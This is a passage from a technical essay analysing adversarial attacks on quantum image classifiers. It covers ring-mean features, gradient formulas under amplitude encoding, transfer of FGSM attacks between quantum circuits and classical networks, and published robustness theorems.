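With the same circuit parameters, the modified measurement gives the same label as subtracting the ring means from the image beforehand, because the two sets of class scores differ only by a common positive factor. A classifier trained in the usual way and given the modified measurement afterwards would therefore score only 0.55 on MNIST. Krumtünger and colleagues report no substantial loss of clean accuracy, so they must have trained with the modified measurement.

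The same equivalence suggests why the modified measurement works better on clean images than training without ring means does. The classifiers trained on mean-free images were tested on ordinary ones, which contain ring means that the circuit had not been trained to handle. The modified measurement discards ring means during both training and testing.

They compared this method with adversarial training, in which they replaced half the training images with FGSM examples from the linear classifier, at strengths between 0.05 and 0.2.

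| | Ring means removed at measurement | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the linear classifier and small network | Improved | Improved more |
| Attacks from the convolutional network and ResNet18 | Improved | Improved less |
| Accuracy on clean images | Mostly kept | Lower |

Adversarial training appeared to help most against attacks generated with the linear classifier, which were the easiest test. After this training, the quantum classifier was more accurate on those attacked images than on clean ones. Krumtünger and colleagues suggest that its decision boundary had moved towards attacked images. The classifier may also have learned to infer the label from the perturbation. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and for a linear classifier the perturbation for a given class looks much the same from image to image, so a model trained on such examples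 can learn which perturbation goes with which class. That would help little against attacks from a convolutional network, which is consistent with the smaller gains there.

When the ring means were removed, the classifiers became more robust to attacks from all four sources, including the two that worked on ordinary images. This is better evidence that ring means are brittle than the comparison between datasets, because removing them changes one feature and keeps the images the same. The result also shows that ring means are not the only vulnerable feature. With the modified measurement, changing them cannot alter the label, so any accuracy these classifiers still lose under attack must come from changes in the variation around the rings.

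### Symmetry doesn't guarantee robust features

A symmetry rules out some features, but a classifier can still rely on brittle ones among those that remain. D'Ambruoso and colleagues found something similar when they marked every training image with a cue that indicated its class. When the cue was a small patch in one of two corners that a rotation could swap, symmetric classifiers could not use its position and mostly learned the content of the image. When the cue was a patch in the centre for one class and patches in all four corners for the other, rotations left it unchanged. Every classifier learned this cue, and accuracy fell to chance without it. Ring means resemble the second cue but occur naturally in the images.

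Results for classical networks are also mixed. Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks withstood attacks better than shift-invariant convolutional ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and that reducing a convolutional network's shift invariance made it more robust. But Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Building in a symmetry can evidently help or hurt robustness, depending on which features it leaves and how the rest of the network uses them.

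Krumtünger and colleagues cite the second result as a reason that white-box attacks on their classifier might affect it differently from transferred ones. They did not compute attacks on the quantum classifier itself, so its accuracy under white-box attack is unknown, and the variation around the rings may be less robust than transferred attacks suggest. They also did not test whether attacks on a quantum classifier fool classical networks. Their framework would suit that test, because the share of an attack's perturbation that falls on ring means can be calculated exactly rather than judged by eye.

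## What theory says about the direction of quantum attacks

Krumtünger and colleagues could derive the features available to their classifier because its symmetry rules out most alternatives. General-purpose circuits lack this symmetry, but amplitude encoding gives an exact formula for their gradients. The formula shows which properties of the gradient follow from the encoding and which depend on the trained circuit.

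### The gradient under amplitude encoding

Amplitude encoding divides the image x by its length, so each measured average has the form

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{\top} A x}{\|x\|^2}$$

Here A is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per pixel, and its entries are the weights that the classifier gives to products of two pixels. It is the real part of U†ZU, where U is the trained circuit and Z the measurement. (The imaginary part cancels because pixel values are real.) Training sets A by adjusting the circuit's angles, and the same matrix then applies to every image. The gradient is

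$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{2\,\big(Ax - f(x)\,x\big)}{\|x\|^2}$$

Subtracting f(x)x makes the gradient perpendicular to the image, so changing overall brightness doesn't affect the classifier's output. The direction of the attack otherwise comes from Ax, which gives each pixel a weighted sum of all the pixels. Because the outcomes of Z are +1 and −1, multiplying by A never makes a vector longer. Two similar images must therefore have similar gradients, whereas the gradient of an ordinary network can jump between similar images when a unit switches on or off.

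A gradient that varies smoothly from image to image can still vary erratically from pixel to pixel. When neighbouring rows of A have opposite signs, an attack brightens one pixel and darkens the next. FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small change in the gradient can reverse the change to a pixel. With several classes, each class has its own matrix, and the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the class gradients. Re-upload circuits have no fixed matrix, because their outputs are sums of sines and cosines.

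### A four-pixel illustration

An invented example with two qubits shows how transfer depends on A. Let the image be x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and suppose the trained circuit amounts to measuring the first qubit. Then A compares the first two pixels with the last two:

$$f(x) = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_3^2 - x_4^2}{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.86} \approx 0.42$$

The gradient of f is about (0.81, 0.68, −1.32, −0.99). FGSM at ε = 0.15 lowers f by darkening the first two pixels and brightening the last two. The image becomes (0.45, 0.35, 0.55, 0.45), and f falls to about −0.22.

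The example uses three linear classifiers. "Halves" computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, "pair" computes x₁ − x₂, and "mixed" adds 1.5 times the pair score to the halves score. All three scores start positive, so a negative score means the attack succeeded.

| Image | Circuit | Halves | Pair | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Attack on circuit: (0.45, 0.35, 0.55, 0.45) | −0.22 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
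| Attack on pair: (0.45, 0.65, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attack on mixed: (0.45, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45) | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The circuit and the halves classifier use the same comparison, so FGSM computes the same perturbation for both, and that perturbation fools both. The pair classifier uses a different comparison, and attacks made against either it or the circuit don't fool the other.

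The attack on the circuit fools the mixed classifier, which also uses the halves comparison, but the attack on the mixed classifier does not fool the circuit. That attack brightens the second pixel, which partly restores the circuit's score. Transfer runs in the same direction in the Melbourne benchmark, although the classical model here is a weighted sum of four pixels and nothing in the example is hard to compute.

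If the circuit instead amounts to measuring the second qubit, A compares pixels 1 and 3 with pixels 2 and 4. FGSM then produces alternating dark and bright pixels, (0.45, 0.65, 0.25, 0.45), and lowers f from 0.21 to −0.40. This attack fools the pair classifier but leaves the halves classifier's score at 0.40. The encoding and the original image are unchanged, but the perturbation is now the finest pattern that four pixels allow.

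Amplitude encoding alone can't guarantee readable perturbations or robust features, because a deep enough circuit can produce any matrix with equally many eigenvalues of +1 and −1, including one that compares alternate pixels across a whole photograph. Proving that quantum gradients follow robust features would require further assumptions about the images, the circuit or the training.

### What the images and training add

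One property of A does favour broad shapes. If a pattern accounts for a share s of an image's squared length, removing it changes f by at most 2√s. A texture with 1% of the squared length can contribute at most 0.2 to f, which ranges from −1 to 1. An ordinary linear classifier can give a faint pattern a very large weight. Standard training does this in Ilyas and colleagues' example with two normal distributions, where it divides by the variance. An amplitude-encoding circuit can't amplify patterns this way. As Berberich and colleagues note, circuits with fixed encoding weights have a similar limit.

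This gives the Melbourne interpretation some theoretical support, but only for circuits whose outputs are well separated. If the highest class average exceeds the next by only 0.05, a texture that contributes 0.2 can still determine the label. Accuracy does not measure the size of these gaps.

The formula also helps explain why some perturbations look noisy. Where pixel j is black, the gradient depends only on the entries in row j of A multiplied by the brighter pixels. If pixel j is black in every training image, those entries don't affect the circuit's output during training. Their values come from the random starting angles and from side effects of training the rest of the circuit. FGSM still changes the pixel by the full ε, in a more or less arbitrary direction.

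This supports the conjecture that unchanging backgrounds caused the scattered noise in the Fraunhofer perturbations, at least where the background was black. The same thing happens in a linear classifier that starts from random weights, because training never adjusts the weights of pixels that are always black. MNIST digits also have black margins, so if this explanation is right, the Melbourne perturbations should look noisier at the edges than in the middle.

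### Simple models as a rival explanation

Perhaps the Melbourne perturbations were readable and transferred well because the circuits were simple models, in which case equally simple classical models would have given the same result. Research on transfer between classical models offers some support for this explanation.

To first order, a perturbation of Euclidean length r, computed from a source model's loss gradient, raises a target model's loss by

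$$r\,\|\nabla L_{\text{target}}\|\,\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this kind of linear approximation to identify what transfer depends on. An attack transfers better if the gradients align and if the target has large gradients. The angle is the same in both directions, so under this approximation any asymmetry must come from how easily each target changes its answer.

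Suppose cos φ is 0.3 (all figures here are invented). A white-box attack on ConvNet has ten times the strength it needs, and one on the circuit has twice the strength it needs. An attack computed on the circuit then has 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the strength needed to fool ConvNet, while one computed on ConvNet has only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 times the strength needed to fool the circuit. Random noise on 784 pixels typically has a cosine of about 1/28, so it has 0.36 times the strength needed to fool ConvNet and fails. This matches the pattern in the Melbourne benchmark: both models are vulnerable to white-box attacks, attacks transfer only from the circuit to ConvNet, and noise does little. The perturbation need not be meaningful to produce this pattern. Measuring the angle between the two gradients would test the explanation directly.

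Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler models are typically better sources of transferable attacks. A complex model's loss surface is irregular, so an attack can settle on a peak that exists only in that model. A simple model's loss surface is more stable, which leads the attack towards changes that also affect other models. They confirmed their analysis on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to deep networks. If the Melbourne circuits count as simple models with small gradients, they should be good sources and difficult targets, as West and colleagues observed. The Fraunhofer amplitude-encoding circuit was also a difficult target, but it was a poor source.

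Other theoretical work suggests the opposite, so a model's simplicity isn't enough to predict which way attacks will transfer. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved that linear classifiers that separate the same data share attack directions, and they extended the result to many two-layer networks. In their setting, attacks on the networks transfer to linear classifiers, but the reverse need not hold. They suggest that attacks on more complex models are more likely to transfer. By that reasoning, attacks on ConvNet should have fooled the circuits more easily than attacks on the circuits fooled ConvNet.

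Low capacity doesn't guarantee readable perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which has one weight per pixel, to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM is the best possible attack on this model, yet they report that people cannot readily see any connection between the perturbation and the difference between a 3 and a 7. The model was simpler than any of the Melbourne circuits, so low capacity alone can't explain the sleeves and trouser legs.

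### Classical models with the same kind of output

A better control is a classical model that computes the same type of function as the circuit. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) came close to this by comparing linear and quadratic classifiers, but it did not match either to a quantum classifier. On a task with two MNIST digits, both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them.

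They then built a variant of MNIST on which attacks failed to transfer between the two. The variant relies on an XOR pattern, which is present when exactly one of two inputs is on. A quadratic classifier can learn this pattern because it multiplies pixels together, which a linear classifier can't do. The pattern resembles the "classically intractable" features that West and colleagues proposed, but the quadratic classifier is itself classical, and any ordinary network with a hidden layer can also learn XOR.

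Tramèr and colleagues also analysed a perturbation that moves an image along the difference between the average images of two classes, which requires no trained source model. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, such perturbations transfer from linear models to more complex ones. The difference between the average T-shirt and the average jumper would presumably show sleeves. If moving images along this difference fooled ConvNet about as often as the circuit's attack did at the same ε, the Melbourne transfer would need no quantum explanation.

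A kernel classifier, which labels an image by comparing it with the training images, would be an even closer match. If it measures similarity by the squared overlap of the normalised images, its score has exactly the form xᵀAx/‖x‖², and its matrix is

$$A = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat{x}_i\,\hat{x}_i^{\top}$$

where x̂ᵢ is a training image divided by its length and αᵢ is a learned weight. Ax is then a weighted sum of training images, in which images that resemble x count for more. An attack on this classifier adds traces of some garments and subtracts traces of others, so it could plausibly draw sleeves, although weights of opposite sign can also cancel the shapes and leave fine texture. Pixels that are always black have a gradient of zero, which removes the background noise.

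West and colleagues compared their circuits only with ConvNet and ResNet18. Comparing the circuits with linear, quadratic and kernel classifiers trained to the same accuracy would help separate the effects of size, accuracy and type of function. If attacks on all of these classical classifiers looked like random noise, there would be reason to look for an explanation specific to the circuits.

### Guarantees against weak attacks

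The most developed theory of attacks on quantum classifiers comes from Dowling and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Melbourne benchmark. They published their theorems in *npj Quantum Information* in January 2026, after a 2024 preprint, and present them as a theoretical basis for the classifiers' reported resistance to classical attacks.

Their guarantee for weak attacks uses the 1-norm distance between states, which is 0 for identical states and 2 for perfectly distinguishable ones. If a two-class circuit outputs y, every state less than |y| away from the original gets the same label, because a quantum circuit can't increase the distance between two states and so a small change before the circuit remains small at the measurement. This is also true of noisy circuits, although noise tends to bring y closer to zero.

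For amplitude encoding with N pixels, the theorem guarantees the label when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{|y|\,\|x\|}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

An average MNIST digit has a squared length of about 88, so the theorem guarantees its label up to ε ≈ 0.17|y|, or about 0.08 for an output of 0.5. Random states on 10 qubits typically give outputs near 0.03, for which the guarantee extends only to 0.005. Even the maximum output of 1 gives no guarantee beyond 0.17, so the theorem can't explain why the Melbourne circuits kept reasonable accuracy on MNIST under ConvNet's attacks at ε = 0.2 and above.

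Dowling and colleagues argue that training pushes outputs away from zero. They conclude that if a circuit has enough training images and its average output in the correct direction exceeds ½, new images will keep the correct label under any attack that moves the state by less than ¼. But individual images can have outputs well below the average. If outputs are at most 1, the average can be ½ even when two thirds of the images have outputs of only ¼, and lower outputs are possible for a smaller share.

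The guarantee covers every sufficiently small perturbation, whether an attacker computed it on a circuit or on ConvNet or chose it at random. It therefore gives no reason to expect classical attacks to fail where quantum attacks of the same size succeed. The guarantee follows from the formula for f, so a classical program that computed f would have the same protection.

### Local and universal attacks

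A local attack changes only a few pixels, but by any amount. Under amplitude encoding, a few pixels usually make up little of the state, so the guarantee for weak attacks applies. If each pixel instead sets the angle of one qubit, changing a single pixel can make the new state perfectly distinguishable from the old one. For this case, Dowling and colleagues derive

$$\Pr\big\{|y(x)-y(x')|\ge\delta\big\} \le \frac{\langle [Z_U, W]^2\rangle}{(d+1)\,\delta^2}$$

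Here W is the operation that turns the original state into the attacked one, Z_U is the matrix U†ZU, and d is the number of amplitudes. The commutator [Z_U, W] = Z_U W − W Z_U is zero if the attack has no effect on the measurement. For a local attack, the size of the commutator indicates how strongly the circuit scrambles information, meaning how far it spreads a disturbance on one qubit to the others. A circuit that scrambles little is hard to fool by changing a few pixels.

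The theorem assumes that the encoded images behave like random states in averages of this kind, and Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will not hold in general. The calculation also keeps W fixed while averaging over states, whereas FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each image. Both methods change nearly every pixel, so the result for local attacks has little bearing on the transfer experiments.

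A universal attack is a single perturbation that changes the label of every input. Dowling and colleagues study it for encodings in which changing the pixels amounts to rotating each qubit separately, which excludes amplitude encoding. They consider an ideal attack that reverses every output without changing its size, and ask how close separate rotations can come to it. If D is the remaining distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

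$$1-e^{-S/2} \;\le\; D \;\le\; 1-e^{-nS}$$

where n is the number of qubits. S measures the entanglement of the ideal attack, that is, how far it is from acting on each qubit separately. At S = 0 the attacker can carry it out exactly. At S = 4, D is at least 0.86. In circuits that Dowling and colleagues call chaotic, S grows in proportion to depth. Circuits built only from Clifford gates, a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, have S = 0 and are always open to a universal attack if the attacker can rotate each qubit freely.

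A large D rules out one ideal attack, but others may exist, and a real attack does not have to preserve the size of every output. The claim that chaotic circuits resist universal attacks in general is therefore a conjecture, which Dowling and colleagues support with simulations. In random circuits with more than six qubits, optimised attacks did no better than random perturbations once the circuits were deep enough. Attacks worked better on circuits trained to distinguish 0s from 1s, but still weakened with depth. A few layers were enough for high accuracy on that task, so a classifier can be accurate without being deep enough to have this protection.

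These theorems are all about attacks on quantum classifiers. None of them covers robust features or the effect of quantum attacks on classical networks. The claim that quantum gradients follow robust features rests on experiments and researchers' interpretations of them. Razavi-Far and colleagues report that even the effectiveness of classical attacks on quantum models depends on the architecture and encoding, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule about what quantum models learn.

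### Can features of a simulated circuit be classically intractable?

West and colleagues use the term "classically intractable" for features that their classical networks apparently did not detect. In computer science, an intractable problem is one that no computer can solve in a reasonable time. They computed these features, and the attacks on them, by simulating 10 and 12 qubits on ordinary computers, so the features are not intractable in that sense.

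The trained 10-qubit classifier reduces to ten matrices of 784 × 784 numbers, one per class. An ordinary computer can use these to classify an image in about six million multiplications, and computing an attack gradient takes a similar amount of computation. An attacker who doesn't know the circuit's parameters could train and simulate another circuit, since attacks on the 200-layer Melbourne circuit also lowered the accuracy of the 500-layer one. The evidence supports the narrower claim that ConvNet and ResNet18 did not learn to rely on the same features after ordinary training.

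West and colleagues expect the difference to grow in larger circuits, whose features classical networks would not detect. Their argument is reasonable for circuits that nobody can simulate. Storing the state of 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes at 16 bytes per amplitude, and 50 qubits take about 18 million gigabytes. Pira and Rebentrost also note that simulating large quantum systems quickly becomes prohibitive. An attacker without a quantum computer could not compute white-box gradients for circuits this large by direct simulation.

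Amplitude encoding needs so few qubits that it is unlikely to lead to circuits of that size. A 12-megapixel colour photograph has 36 million values, which fit into 26 qubits, and a simulator can store their state in about one gigabyte. A classifier of photographs would become hard to simulate only if it used many more qubits or a different encoding, such as one qubit per pixel. The experiments with amplitude encoding provide little evidence about what such a circuit would learn.

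Large circuits must also be trainable, and Dowling and colleagues point out that the known ways of keeping gradients from vanishing lead to circuits that ordinary computers can simulate. They also cite evidence that, with noise, deep circuits are only about as useful as shallow ones for the kind of measurement classifiers use. Researchers don't yet know whether a circuit can be trainable, robust and hard to simulate at the same time.

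Even a circuit that nobody can simulate might be easy to fool, because an attacker needs only a perturbation that points partly in the right direction, not the circuit's exact output. The attacker may be able to get one from a classical network trained on the same images. For example, if the circuit recognises jumpers by their sleeves, a classical network can learn to do so too. Dowling and colleagues leave it to future work to connect how hard a classifier is to fool with how hard it is to simulate.

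If a large circuit relied only on features that classical networks cannot detect, attacks that changed only those features would fail to transfer in either direction, as they did for the Fraunhofer amplitude-encoding circuit. The one-way transfer seen in the Melbourne benchmark would disappear.
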